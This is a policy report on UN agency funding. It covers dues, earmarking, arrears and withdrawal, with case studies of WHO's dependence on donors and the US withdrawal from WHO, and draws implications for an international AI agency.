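# Earmarked Funding and Withdrawal Threats at UN Agencies, and What They Imply for an International AI Agency

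## How UN agencies are funded and how members leave

The United Nations system consists of the UN and several dozen bodies that work under or alongside it, including fifteen specialized agencies such as the World Health Organization (WHO) and the International Labour Organization (ILO). Each specialized agency is an autonomous organization with its own members, budget and governing body, and an agreement links it to the UN. Governments supply most of the money, and they have long used it to press for things they could not win by a vote. Some give money that the agency may spend only on purposes they choose. Others pay their dues late or not at all, and occasionally one leaves or announces that it will. What can a government obtain from an international agency by tying, delaying or ending its support?

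Proposals for an international AI agency often give it the job of checking whether powerful models have dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards. Few governments can run such tests, and those that can use national institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute. A new agency would probably begin by borrowing these institutes' staff, computers and results. Two or three governments would then control resources the agency could not work without. UN agencies have depended on a few governments for decades, mostly for money, and their history is probably the best evidence of what concessions a government can extract from an agency that depends on it.

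### Dues

Every member of the UN or of a specialized agency owes dues, called assessed contributions. The Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2025), a briefing for the US Congress, describes dues as a legal obligation that a country accepts when it joins.

A scale of assessments sets each member's share of the UN's regular budget. The General Assembly, in which all 193 members sit, revises the scale every three years according to capacity to pay. The formula starts with a country's share of world national income, averaged over several years, and reduces it for countries with heavy foreign debt or low income per head. Each member's share must be at least 0.001 percent and at most 22 percent. The other members cover any amount the formula would assign to a country above that ceiling. According to Tamonan (2026), in *Inside the shrinking income of the United Nations*, only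 the United States has reached the ceiling; China pays 20 percent and Japan 6.9 percent.

The minimum contribution to the 2026 regular budget of $3.45 billion is roughly $35,000. The United States owes $767 million for the same year, according to *Cut to the Quick* (Hendra, 2026), a paper by a former UN assistant secretary-general. Yet each member has one vote in the General Assembly, whatever it pays, and the Assembly almost always adopts the budget by consensus and otherwise by a two-thirds majority. Peacekeeping has a separate scale, under which the five permanent members of the Security Council pay more. Some specialized agencies copy the UN's scale and others use their own formulas. The Universal Postal Union lets each member choose its contribution class.

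Dues rarely arrive on time, so an agency covers the gap from a working capital fund, a reserve that it spends while it waits and refills when the money comes in. The fund can cover short delays, but not a large member staying behind for long. The Hindustan Times (2026) reported that the UN began 2026 with no liquidity reserves.

### Core, earmarked and in-kind support

A voluntary contribution is money that a government or other donor chooses to give beyond any dues it owes. Some bodies, such as the children's fund UNICEF, have no dues and rely entirely on voluntary contributions. Core funding is money that the agency may spend as its governing body decides, including dues and voluntary contributions without conditions. Earmarked funding is a voluntary contribution that the donor restricts to a theme, a country or a project. Baumann and Weinlich (2021), in *Funding the UN*, write that earmarked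 funding is voluntary, stays identified with the donor country, and bypasses the agency's governing body.

Some earmarks are more restrictive than others. Several donors may pool money for a group of agencies, or for one theme within a single agency, as with the UN Population Fund's fund for maternal and newborn health. A developing country may also pay for UN work within its borders and specify the use, a practice common in Latin America. In the most common and most restrictive form, one donor pays one agency for one project or program. The agency often keeps this money in a single-donor trust fund, whose terms the donor negotiates.

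An agency can be mostly earmarked although every member pays its dues. Take an invented agency with fifty members, a dues budget of $100 million and no arrears (all figures in millions of dollars):

| Member | Dues | Voluntary, unrestricted | Earmarked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22 | 4 | 110 | 136 |
| B | 20 | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| C | 8 | 12 | 50 | 70 |
| 47 others | 50 | 4 | 10 | 64 |
| All | 100 | 20 | 180 | 300 |

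Donors have earmarked 60 percent of this agency's income, and no member has broken a rule. The governing body, where A has one vote in fifty, allocates $120 million, while A alone chooses the purpose of $110 million. If nobody gave less, the members would have to raise the dues budget from $100 million to $160 million to bring the earmarked share down to half, and few finance ministries would accept that increase. The rules also don't restrict A's strongest means of pressure, which is to let its projects lapse. That would cost the agency $110 million without breaching any obligation, whereas withholding dues would cost it $22 million and put A in breach.

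The UN system took in $68.3 billion in 2024, by Tamonan's count from UN statistics. Donors earmarked $41.4 billion of it, about 61 percent. Dues brought in $13.8 billion and unrestricted voluntary gifts only $5.3 billion. The earmarked share was about 58 percent in 2019, based on figures from the Dag Hammarskjöld Foundation's *The way in which the UN is financed*, and about 67 percent in 2022, based on those in Devex's *Inside the finances of the United Nations*. Donors cut earmarked projects first, so the decline after 2022 doesn't show that they have changed their minds about earmarking. Within the development system, the part of the UN that delivers aid, the United Nations (2025) traced 95 percent of the fall in contributions in 2023 to earmarked money. Core contributions then fell by 27 percent in 2025, the largest annual drop on record by Hendra's account.

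Some sources cite an earmarked share near 80 percent, which covers only the UN development system and excludes peacekeeping. Core contributions, both assessed and voluntary, made up 18.8 percent of the $45.6 billion that system received in 2023.

Governments can also contribute in kind, by providing staff, laboratories, equipment or tests instead of money. Public-sector accounting standards have let agencies leave donated services out of their accounts, so funding figures tend to understate this support. The figures also do not show how hard it may be to replace. Any willing donor can fill a budget gap, but a specialized laboratory takes years to build and its staff take years to train. The time an agency needs to find another source for what a departing member supplied may therefore be a better measure of its exposure than the sum involved.

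### Why donors earmark

The reason scholars most often give for earmarking is control. Suppose member A of the invented agency has another $10 million to give. Fifty members decide how to use the money if it goes into the core budget, but A decides if it earmarks the money. Baumann and Weinlich point out that a donor cannot gain this control by giving more core money, because at the UN, unlike at the development banks, larger core contributions do not bring more votes. Earmarking is therefore a donor's preferred way, and sometimes its only way, to feel sure where its money goes.

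They also list other causes. Parliaments wanted visible, countable results. Several ministries within one government each ran their own grants to the UN, often knowing little about the others' grants. Emergencies required money quickly. Some of these causes reflect the wish for control and others are administrative habit, which may help explain why donors keep earmarking even though earmarked projects tend to get lower success ratings than comparable core-funded ones.

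Graham (2024), in *How Funding Sidelined Multilateralism at the United Nations*, traces the growth of earmarked funding to rule changes in the 1960s, whereas most accounts start in the 1990s, when earmarked money grew steeply and core money stagnated. The UN's voluntary programs still prohibited earmarks in the 1960s, but they changed their rules when states such as the Netherlands and Sweden offered extra money for particular purposes. Neither country meant to move decisions out of the governing bodies, and the gifts were supposed to supplement core money. Decades later, other donors used the same rules to replace core money with earmarked money. This matters for the design of a new agency because the rule change that caused the harm looked harmless, and even generous, when members approved it.

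Formal voting rights are therefore a poor guide to who runs an agency's program. Hendra cites a study by the research institutes Cepei and IDOS, which found that only 12 percent of the development system's funding is core voluntary money under a board's oversight.

### Arrears, lost votes and departure

Arrears are dues that a member owes but has not paid. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member loses its vote in the General Assembly once its arrears equal or exceed its dues for the previous two full years. The Assembly may waive this penalty if conditions beyond the member's control prevented payment, which mostly helps poor states and states at war.

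The threshold limits how far behind a member can fall but does little to prevent late payment. Suppose a member owes $22 million a year and pays nothing for two years. It then owes $44 million and loses its vote. Had it paid $1 million just before the deadline, it would owe $43 million and keep its vote. From then on it must pay a little over $21 million a year to stay below the threshold, which is nearly its normal bill. A government that handles the rule carefully can therefore withhold almost two years' dues indefinitely without losing its vote, though it can do this only once. The United States paid $725 million in September 2026, which removed the immediate threat to its vote for 2027 but left $1.31 billion of regular-budget debt, according to NDTV's *UN's Next Chief Faces Wars, Divisions, And An Empty Bank Account* (2026). Article 19 applies only to the General Assembly, so a permanent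 member of the Security Council keeps its veto however much it owes.

Most other organizations have a similar rule, and most also say how a member may leave. The table covers the main organizations, including UNESCO (the UN's educational, scientific and cultural agency) and two inspection bodies, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

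| Organization | Time between notice and exit | When arrears cost a member its vote |
|---|---|---|
| UN | The Charter has no exit clause | Arrears reach two full years' dues |
| WHO | One year for the United States, which reserved that right on joining; the constitution has no exit clause | The World Health Assembly may suspend the vote, and by its own policy does so at two years' arrears |
| UNESCO | Until December 31 of the year after the notice | Arrears exceed the dues of the current and the previous year |
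| ILO | Two years | Arrears reach two full years' dues |
| IAEA | The Statute sets no waiting period | Arrears reach two full years' dues |
| OPCW | 90 days, and the state must cite extraordinary events that threaten its supreme interests | Arrears reach two full years' dues |

The Universal Postal Union requires a year's notice from members that want to leave. Indonesia is the only state that has tried to leave the UN itself, in 1965, and it came back the following year. The UN treated its absence as a pause in cooperation, so Indonesia did not have to reapply.

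A notice of withdrawal is a state's formal statement that it will leave. The state remains a member until the waiting period ends, so it keeps its vote and still owes dues. It can also take the notice back during that time, so the state and the agency can negotiate until the period ends.

The rules on debts at exit vary more. Under UNESCO's constitution, a departing member still owes what it owed on the day it left. The ILO's constitution makes withdrawal conditional on the member having met its financial obligations. The IAEA's Statute holds the member to its budget obligations for the year of departure. But an agency has no practical means of collecting from a government that refuses to pay, so the debt matters mainly if the state wants to return or cares about its reputation as a debtor.

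### Four forms of pressure

Earmarking is the mildest form of pressure and involves no threat. The donor stays a member, pays its dues and steers the agency's work towards its own priorities, and the agency usually welcomes the money. Earmarking counts as pressure only if the agency would have spent unrestricted money differently, which is often hard to establish.

Withholding means deliberately delaying or refusing to pay dues while remaining a member. It breaks a legal obligation, but it is easy to start and reverse, and the state can release the money in portions as others meet its terms. Hendra describes a recent example, a diplomatic note in which the United States offered to pay "a significant portion" of its 2026 dues if the Secretary-General carried out nine reforms. Until June 2026, the UN's accounting rules made the damage worse, because the UN had to credit unspent money back to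 members even if it was unspent only because members had never paid it. The General Assembly has changed that rule for a four-year trial, according to the Hindustan Times.

Giving notice of withdrawal makes a state's threat to leave more serious and sets a date for its departure. The pressure this puts on other members depends on whether they believe the state will leave and how much of its contribution they could replace by then. Once it leaves, the state stops accruing dues and loses its vote and its seat on the governing body. Because it can no longer threaten to leave, it can bargain only by offering to return.

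Each case, from the ILO in the 1970s to the OPCW in 2026, raises the same four questions:

1. What did the government demand?
2. What did it threaten, or do?
3. What did the agency or its other members concede?
4. What did the dispute cost each side?

The third question is the hardest to answer, because agencies often adopt reforms they had already planned and governments then claim the credit. The fourth requires weighing the dues a state saves by leaving against the influence it loses over rules that may still affect it.

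The IAEA and the OPCW are not specialized agencies, a status the UN Charter reserves for bodies that have an agreement with the UN's Economic and Social Council. The IAEA's agreement is with the General Assembly, and it reports to both the Assembly and the Security Council. The OPCW is an independent organization created by the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it cooperates with the UN under a separate agreement. This report includes them because their work is the closest to what an AI agency would do. Both check whether states keep commitments about a dangerous technology, fund their regular budgets from assessed dues, and send samples to laboratories that belong to their member states.

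## How earmarked money shaped the work of the World Health Organization

In the early 1970s about three-quarters of WHO's money came from dues, and its members decided together how to spend that share. By 2020–21 dues supplied only 12 percent. Members had frozen their dues, and WHO had accepted money that donors offered for purposes they cared about. It is harder to say whether donors steered the agency into work its members would not have chosen, and most of the evidence comes from WHO's budgets.

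### How dues became the smaller part

In the early 1980s the World Health Assembly, where every member has one vote, decided that WHO dues could rise only with inflation, and in 1993 it ended the inflation adjustment too. *Flexibly funding WHO?* (Iwunna, Kennedy and Harmer, 2023) found that dues were still near their mid-1990s level three decades later. At 2 percent inflation, a fixed sum loses about 45 percent of its buying power in thirty years. WHO's leaders could not persuade members to make up the loss. Margaret Chan, Director-General until 2017, found higher contributions "hard to sell" to parliaments and the public, according to *The financial sustainability of the World Health Organization* (Reddy, Mazhar and Lencucha, 2018).

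WHO's budget grew from $1.65 billion in 1998–99 to $4.23 billion ten years later, according to *Trojan Multilateralism* (Sridhar and Woods 2013). The paper's figures imply that donors supplied about 95 percent of the growth.

| Period | Dues as a share of WHO's money | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1970s | about 75% | Iwunna and colleagues |
| 1990 | 46% | Reddy and colleagues |
| 1998–99 | 51% | Sridhar and Woods |
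| 2008–09 | 23% | Sridhar and Woods |
| 2020–21, of money received | 12% | Iwunna and colleagues |
| 2020–21, of the approved budget | 16% | Calculated from their figures |
| 2026–27, of the approved budget | about 17% | Estimate, explained below |

The share seems to rise during the 1990s because the counting method differs between sources. The two figures for 2020–21 differ because the Assembly approved a budget of $5.8 billion but WHO received $8.0 billion. Most of the excess was donations for the COVID-19 response.

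The Assembly approved a base budget of $4.2 billion for 2026–27 (WHO 2025). This covers WHO's regular work but excludes polio eradication, emergency operations and some special programs. The whole budget is around $6.2 billion, according to the science magazine Undark (2025). Two 20 percent increases raised members' dues on paper from $957 million in 2022–23 to about $1.38 billion. But the United States, which owed about 23 percent of the dues, left WHO in January 2026, so the remaining members owe about $1.06 billion. Devex's *WHO secures 60% of base budget for the next two years* reported that the second increase would bring in roughly $180 million, which is consistent with excluding the US share.

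A few donors supply much of the rest. In 2020–21 Germany gave $1,268 million, the Gates Foundation $751 million, the United States $693 million, Britain $487 million and the European Commission $466 million, according to Down To Earth's *Historic 20% increase in assessed contributions*. Together they provided nearly half of what WHO received. Germany's first place was unusual, since over the decade as a whole the United States gave the most voluntary money, followed by the Gates Foundation and Britain. The United States had suspended its support in 2020.

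In 2020–21, donors restricted about 89 percent of the voluntary money for WHO's programs to particular projects or purposes and another 7 percent to broad themes such as universal health coverage, leaving 4 percent for WHO to spend as it chose. The Gates Foundation earmarked every grant it made to WHO from 1998 to 2022, according to Kennedy (2024). The pandemic gifts went mainly to emergency operations and polio, and Iwunna and colleagues found that none of the additional money went to the base budget.

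### How a budget line gets filled

The Secretariat, WHO's staff under the Director-General, drafts a budget for the next two years, and the Assembly approves it. The approved budget sets planned spending on each line, but only the dues are provided with it. The Secretariat has to raise the rest from donors, who each choose which lines to pay for. WHO signed 1,300 separate agreements for such gifts in 2021 alone. The Secretariat can use dues and the few unrestricted gifts to top up the lines that donors have left short.

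Suppose the Assembly approves $100 million for vaccines and $100 million for chronic disease, and dues bring in $40 million. Donors offer $95 million for vaccines and $10 million for chronic disease. The Secretariat puts $5 million of the dues into vaccines and the other $35 million into chronic disease. Vaccines are then fully funded, while chronic disease has 45 percent of its budget, although the members voted for equal budgets. This breaks no rule, and no member can force a donor to give more to chronic disease.

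The same choices affect staffing, because a unit whose budget line is underfunded can't hire. *Evidence uptake is only part of the process*, an interview study of how WHO writes its malaria guidelines, reports that one philanthropic organization supplied more than half of the malaria program's operating budget and paid for key posts at headquarters and in the regional offices. The program reported its spending to that organization in regular review meetings. WHO officials and outsiders, including people from donor organizations, told the interviewers that donors had no direct influence on policy decisions, though one person described indirect influence. Iwunna and colleagues write that dues cover 95 percent of staff costs, which would limit donors' influence over posts. That figure is hard to reconcile with the donor-funded posts in the malaria program, or with the thousands of people whom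 polio money has employed.

Some donors also gained a formal say in how WHO programs were run. By 1994, many earmarked gifts went to freestanding programs inside WHO whose management committees included donors (M'ikanatha and Welliver, *Strengthening the WHO in the pandemic era*, 2021). The Assembly's rule of one vote per member did not apply to those committees.

### Polio and chronic disease

In 1988 the World Health Assembly set out to eradicate polio by 2000. The wild virus still circulates in Pakistan and Afghanistan, but cases have fallen by more than 99.9 percent since then, according to *Seroprevalence of Poliovirus Types 1, 2, and 3 Among Children*, a study from Pakistan. CIDRAP's *WHO too reliant on funding from donor organizations, paper argues* summarizes a 2025 analysis of the Gates Foundation's grants by Kennedy and colleagues at Queen Mary University of London. The foundation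 gave WHO $5.5 billion between 2000 and 2024, and almost 60 percent of it, $3.2 billion, went to polio. In 2022 and 2023 the foundation supplied 56.5 percent of WHO's polio money.

Non-communicable diseases, such as heart disease, cancer and diabetes, cause 74 percent of deaths worldwide. Over the same 25 years the foundation gave WHO $58.5 million for work on cervical cancer, $51.8 million for work on smoking and $70.7 million for work on nutrition. Its polio grants were about eighteen times these three sums combined. Kennedy and colleagues call a subject that no large donor wants to pay for a "pocket of poverty" in WHO's budget. They don't regard the foundation's small grants for strengthening health systems (less than 1 percent of the total) as a problem in themselves, because other donors pay for that work.

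Critics often point out how few people now catch polio. Air Quality News' *Are donations distracting the World Health Organization from real priorities?* counts 12 cases in 2023. That number covers only the wild virus and omits outbreaks that descend from the weakened virus in oral vaccine. A low case count is a weak argument against the spending, because the cost per case of any eradication program rises sharply as the program nears its goal, and the disease can return if the work stops. The members themselves chose the goal of eradication, but the donors decided the scale of the program, and members might have spent less on it had they been free to use the $3.2 billion for something else.

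Polio money also paid for work that had little to do with polio. The program's country staff helped strengthen health systems generally, so in some poor countries a disease program provided part of the ordinary health service. In 2017 the World Health Assembly noted "with great concern" how much WHO relied on this money, and asked for a plan for when it ended.

The polio program's partners cut its money and staff in countries that had already eliminated the disease, expecting governments to take over the essential services, but few did. Outbreaks then hit the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Nigeria and Guinea, among others, and donors had to commit large sums again, according to *Impediments to Progress Toward Polio Eradication During 2014–2024*. Generous earmarked funding can leave an agency exposed, because its staff and services come to depend on money that only the donor can decide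 to continue.

### What the budget studies found

The most cited study of earmarking's effect on WHO's agenda is *WHO's budgetary allocations and burden of disease*, published in the Lancet by Stuckler, King and colleagues (2008). They compared WHO's budgets from 1994–95 to 2008–09 with the deaths and disability that different diseases cause. They matched 14 budget lines to infectious disease (which here includes maternal, newborn and nutritional conditions), five to non-communicable disease, and one to injuries and violence. About a third of the budget had no link to a particular disease, and they assumed it was divided like the rest.

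Infectious disease received 91 percent of donors' money, and non-communicable disease received 8 percent. The shares of the regular budget, which comes from dues, were 61 percent and 38 percent. The difference was greatest for vaccines, where donors provided $512.4 million and the regular budget $14.3 million. WHO also divided its money almost identically in Africa, where infectious diseases cause roughly three-quarters of deaths, and in the Western Pacific, which includes China and Australia and where non-communicable diseases cause almost three-quarters. This is probably the study's strongest result, since an agency that budgeted by need would have divided its money differently in the two regions.

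However, the gap between 61 and 91 percent doesn't measure how much donors changed WHO's spending. In the invented example above, chronic disease received 87.5 percent of the dues only because donors had already paid for vaccines. If WHO's Secretariat used dues in this way, the regular budget overstates how much members wanted to spend on chronic disease. Had donors given the same money without conditions, infectious disease would probably have received between 61 percent and the 87 percent that WHO actually spent on it. Even 61 percent is high for diseases that caused well under half of all deaths, so donors seem to have strengthened a preference that members already had. Stuckler and colleagues also concede that current deaths are not the only sensible guide to spending, because some infections can spread fast.

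Sridhar and Woods found a similar pattern in the 2008–09 budget. Infectious disease received 25 percent of core money and non-communicable disease 8 percent, a ratio of about three to one. In the donors' money the shares were 60 and 3.9 percent, or about fifteen to one. They judge that the core budget roughly matched the world's burden of disease, but that judgment seems generous given how many people die of non-communicable diseases. Their figures differ from those of Stuckler and colleagues, apparently because Sridhar and Woods excluded spending without a disease label when calculating the shares.

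Sridhar and Woods use "Trojan multilateralism" for funding that looks like support for an international body but brings in the goals of individual governments. To judge how much control this gives donors, they treat WHO as an agent of several principals, its member governments, which need incentives, information and monitoring to control it. They describe a mixed picture. Earmarking lets donors offer strong incentives, but it helps them less with information, because the Director-General appoints the expert panels and receives their reports, so WHO's staff still know more than any one government. Monitoring is also hard, because the directors of WHO's six regional offices answer to the governments of their regions.

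The malaria interviews fit this account. Donors have a great deal of influence over how much work WHO does on a subject, but less over its conclusions. Large contributors have tried to influence the conclusions too, which they can do without earmarking money. M'ikanatha and Welliver mention guidelines on sugar, tobacco and breast-milk substitutes, where big member states opposed evidence-based policies for political reasons.

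The newer study of Gates grants covers only one donor, which supplied 9.5 percent of WHO's revenue from 2010 through 2023. Kennedy and colleagues coded every grant to WHO on the foundation's website by purpose, so their figures show well what the foundation paid for, but not what WHO would have done without the grants. Not every restricted gift imposes an outside priority on an agency. Weinlich, Baumann and colleagues (2020), in *Earmarking in the multilateral development system*, found that the effects depend on how tight the restriction is and how closely the purpose matches the agency's own plans. That match is difficult to check because the contracts and evaluations are usually not public.

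### The case for earmarked money

Donors and some officials argue that earmarked money adds to what WHO would otherwise have. WHO told CIDRAP that its work with the Gates Foundation had saved millions of lives, and a foundation spokesperson said that governments should carry the main responsibility for WHO's budget. The history partly supports them. Members froze their dues in the early 1980s, before donors supplied most of the money, so donations didn't cause the freeze, although they probably made it easier to maintain. With dues alone, WHO would have shrunk year after year.

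But earmarked money adds less than its face value. Staff have to negotiate and report on the funding agreements, and they spend a growing amount of time courting donors. The money also doesn't reach the underfunded parts of the budget. WHO received $2.2 billion more than its approved budget in 2020–21, and none of the excess went to its base programs.

Because the Assembly approves the budget, most gifts go to purposes that members have already endorsed, which helps keep donors from inventing programs of their own. But approval doesn't set a firm ceiling or rank the budget lines by priority. WHO's income exceeded the approved budget in every two-year period from 2012–13 to 2020–21. And when members have endorsed every important purpose, donors' choices decide which ones get money.

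Some governments say they restrict their gifts because they doubt WHO's management, and they have had reason to. A British review of 43 organizations in 2011 criticized WHO for having no formal disclosure policy and publishing too little about its programs, as Sridhar and Woods report. Regional directors had full power over appointments in their regions, which limited headquarters' control over them. But earmarking made the management problem worse. By the 1990s critics described an agency that was "increasingly dispersed and uncoordinated", with priorities that followed the donors. Separate programs with separate committees were a large part of the reason.

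Donors to the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria hold seats on its board and usually give money without tying it to a project. The Fund's task is also narrow, so donors know roughly what they are paying for. Britain's review rated the Fund's openness highly, so good management may explain part of donors' trust. But their votes and the Fund's defined purpose probably explain much of it too, and WHO can't offer either without giving up its members' equal votes or its broad mandate. At WHO, donors have instead accepted looser earmarking. Gifts for broad themes grew from $14 million in 2010–11 to $480 million in 2020–21, while wholly unrestricted gifts rose only from $235 million to $285 million.

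### Raising dues, 2021–2026

The COVID-19 pandemic gave members a reason to reconsider how they funded WHO. In 2021 the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed how WHO and governments had handled the pandemic, recommended that dues cover about two-thirds of the base budget, so that donors' conditions would no longer govern most of WHO's regular work. WHO's oversight committee thought up to 100 percent was possible. A working group of members settled on half, and the Assembly accepted its report in May 2022. Under this plan, dues would rise from $957 million, or 22 percent of the base budget for 2022–23, to $2.18 billion by 2028–29 if possible, and otherwise by 2030–31.

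Iwunna and colleagues welcomed the plan but thought it addressed the wrong problem. It raises the minimum amount of core funding but doesn't change donors' reasons for earmarking, so the base budget might depend less on donors without growing. Members also agreed to consider a replenishment, at which governments and foundations would together pledge money for several years. In 2024 WHO held its first investment round along those lines, aiming to raise $7 billion by 2028.

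The Assembly approved the first 20 percent increase in 2023 and the second in May 2025. Two more 20 percent increases would bring dues to about $1.98 billion, or 45 percent of the 2022–23 base budget, so members would need larger increases to reach half. The remaining members together owe about $325 million more than they did in 2022–23, but two-thirds of that only replaces the $219 million that the United States owed before it left. As a result, dues still cover about 17 percent of the total approved budget, compared with 16 percent in 2020–21.

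By May 2025 WHO had secured 60 percent of its base budget for 2026–27, compared with 50 and 43 percent at the same stage of the two previous budget periods. Part of the improvement came from WHO cutting the budget by about a fifth. WHO was still $1.5 billion short, according to Health Policy Watch's *Nations approve WHO membership fee increase as US exit squeezes budget*. China promised $50 million a year, and Mongolia and Cambodia gave voluntary money for the first time. Undark expected the Gates Foundation to become WHO's largest funder, though the foundation says it wants its share to shrink.

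Dues came up again in the campaign to choose the next Director-General. Budi Gunadi Sadikin, Indonesia's health minister and a candidate, said in November 2026 that dues should cover more than half of WHO's regular funding, according to CNA's *Countries must pay more towards WHO*. He also wants WHO to do fewer things with more money for each, and wants the United States to rejoin. The other six candidates come from Belgium, Botswana, China, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and Spain. The Executive Board will nominate up to three candidates in January 2027, and the Assembly will choose among them in May.

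Raising dues to half of the $4.2 billion two-year base budget would bring them to $2.1 billion. The remaining members owe about $1.06 billion, so they would have to pay roughly another $500 million a year, or between $2 million and $3 million each on average. That is far more than Budi suggested when he said the increase would be less than a hundred million dollars, and far more than the tens of thousands of dollars per country that CNA reported. He is about right for the smallest members. Belize owed $9,970 for the whole of 2022–23 and could easily double that. Large economies would pay most of the increase, and they could choose to earmark the money instead.

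## The United States withdrawal from the World Health Organization

The United States, the largest of those economies, now pays WHO nothing. It gave notice in 2020 that it would leave, took that back, and gave notice again in 2025. It declared its departure complete on January 22, 2026, but WHO's other members have not accepted that it has left, because it did not pay its dues first.

### Two notices

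President Donald Trump halted US funding for WHO in April 2020 and accused the agency of deferring to China over COVID-19. In May he wrote to the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, that he would make the halt permanent and reconsider US membership unless WHO committed to major improvements within 30 days. In July he gave formal notice of withdrawal, to take effect a year later. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the World Health Organization* noted that the law on US membership requires the country to keep paying dues through the end of the fiscal year and doesn't make clear whether a president can leave without Congress. Joe Biden became president halfway through the notice period and reversed the decision on his first day, before either issue had to be resolved. US funding also resumed, and totaled $1.284 billion in 2022–23, according to Cullinan (2026),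 in *Member States to Discuss US Withdrawal from WHO*.

Trump signed a new order on January 20, 2025, hours after returning to office, and the UN received the formal notice two days later. According to HHS, the US health department, the government then ended all funding, recalled the American staff and contractors from WHO's offices, stopped hundreds of joint activities, and left WHO's committees and working groups.

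### Whether the United States could leave

Steven Solomon, WHO's principal legal officer, says in NPR's *The U.S. says its divorce from WHO is final on Jan. 22* (2026) that the drafters of WHO's constitution deliberately left out a withdrawal clause because they thought a universal organization would better protect the world from the spread of disease. When seven Soviet-bloc states announced in 1949 and 1950 that they were leaving, WHO listed them as inactive members. All of them had returned by 1956, and WHO accepted a symbolic payment for the years they had missed, according to *Stars and Stripes No Longer Flying at WHO* (Fletcher, 2026).

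Congress reserved the US right to leave on a year's notice when it authorized membership in 1948. It added a condition, now in Title 22 of the U.S. Code, that the country's financial obligations "shall be met in full for the Organization's current fiscal year". The World Health Assembly accepted US membership on those terms.

The government gave the year's notice but paid no dues for 2024 or 2025. The State Department told NPR that it would pay nothing because WHO's failures in the pandemic had already cost Americans too much. An official also denied that the United States had to pay before leaving, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. completes withdrawal from World Health Organization* (2026). The best argument for that position is probably that the proviso doesn't say what happens if the United States leaves without paying. But American statutes ordinarily use "provided, however"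 to attach a condition, and the right to leave exists only because WHO's members accepted the resolution that contains the proviso. WHO seems to have the stronger legal case, but it may be claiming too much. It wants two years' dues, while the words "current fiscal year" suggest that the United States has to pay only one year's to leave. The United States would still owe the other year's dues, but that debt wouldn't prevent the exit.

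Lawrence Gostin, a professor of global health law at Georgetown University, argues that Trump also needed an act of Congress to leave, because the United States had joined through one. He doesn't expect this to stop the president, since nobody has sued and Congress has shown no interest.

Press reports gave three different figures for the debt. The United States owed $130.3 million for each of 2024 and 2025, or $260.6 million in total. Another figure, $278 million, which some reports round to $280 million, is the same debt at January 2026 exchange rates. WHO bills its larger members half in dollars and half in Swiss francs, and the franc gained more than a tenth against the dollar during 2025, which would account for the difference. The lowest figure, "more than $133 million", comes from an early version of an Associated Press story, Stobbe and Shastri's *After 78 years as a founding member,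 U.S. fully withdraws from WHO* (2026). It is close to a single year's dues, and the Associated Press later corrected it to about $280 million.

If the United States is still a member, the debt is also growing. WHO's *Assessed contributions* (2025) lists the US share for 2026 as $155.6 million, which would bring the total to about $416 million before any exchange-rate adjustment. WHO's Secretariat drew up the 2026–27 budget without the US share and did not ask the other members to cover it.

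### What the members decided

WHO's 34-member Executive Board was supposed to advise the Assembly on the US withdrawal in February 2026 but took no position. AFP's *WHO assembly to decide on US withdrawal in May* (2026) reported that Israel was the only board member to speak about the withdrawal and considered the matter closed. China, which isn't on the board, said it was astonished that the other members had kept silent.

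The Assembly also avoided a direct ruling. In May 2026 one of its two main committees agreed, without debate, to suspend the US vote from May 2027 if the dues for 2024–25 were still unpaid, according to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s*. This is WHO's ordinary penalty for long arrears, and the same resolution applied it to nine developing countries. Because only members have votes to suspend, Gian Luca Burci, a former WHO legal counsel, reads the decision as a refusal to accept the withdrawal. Unless it pays, the United States will have no vote in choosing the next Director-General.

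The unsettled status makes it easy for the United States to return. A later president could probably resume membership without applying again, and the Soviet precedent suggests that WHO might accept less than the full debt.

### The US case, and what the United States obtained

Trump's order said the United States was leaving because WHO had mishandled the pandemic, had failed to reform, and could not show that it was independent of its members' political influence. In CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026), the health and state departments said that WHO had declared an emergency too late, praised China's response despite early signs that China was underreporting cases, and played down transmission by people without symptoms. They said it had made no meaningful reforms after the pandemic. Officials also complained that the United States paid too much and that none of WHO's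 nine directors-general had been American.

Some of these criticisms are fair. WHO at one point advised the public against wearing masks, and it officially withdrew its claim that the virus wasn't airborne only in 2024. WHO replied that no organization had got everything right, but that it had acted quickly and shared what it knew. Peter Singer, a former adviser to Tedros, thinks that even scientifically defensible decisions appear to have reduced trust in WHO, and he wants its staff to argue against their decisions before making them. Opponents of the withdrawal mainly argue that it is the wrong remedy. Tom Frieden, a former director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), said that leaving "gives the U.S. less say and less warning" and produces no reform.

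The complaint about cost is weaker. According to HHS, US dues averaged $111 million a year and voluntary contributions about $570 million. The government could have ended the voluntary payments, 84 percent of the total, and stayed a member in good standing. The 22 percent ceiling already limited US dues.

It is hard to say what Washington obtained, because the order listed complaints but set no conditions for the United States to stay. Tedros said in February 2025 that he would welcome American suggestions, according to the Vietnamese broadcaster VOV. Third World Network, an advocacy group that follows WHO's meetings, reported that some board members wanted changes that might persuade Washington to reconsider, while others thought such changes would compromise WHO's independence.

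WHO doesn't appear to have adopted any reform on American terms since then. In May 2025 its members adopted a pandemic agreement that Trump had ordered US diplomats to stop negotiating. The Assembly began a wider review of global health bodies in May 2026, but WHO's *Member States establish joint process to support reforms of global health architecture* gives other reasons for it, such as shrinking budgets and too many overlapping organizations.

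Trump had long objected that China paid WHO much less than the United States did. China's share of WHO dues rose from 15.3 percent to 20 percent for 2026, but not because of the withdrawal. WHO copies the UN's scale of assessments, and the UN General Assembly had adopted a new scale on December 24, 2024, four weeks before the withdrawal order.

The 2020 threat looked more like bargaining than the 2025 one. It began with a funding halt, which was easy to reverse, followed by a demand with a 30-day deadline. But Trump announced after only 11 days that he was ending the relationship. The Assembly had meanwhile agreed to an independent review of the pandemic response, but European governments had proposed it before he wrote his letter, so it was probably not a concession to him.

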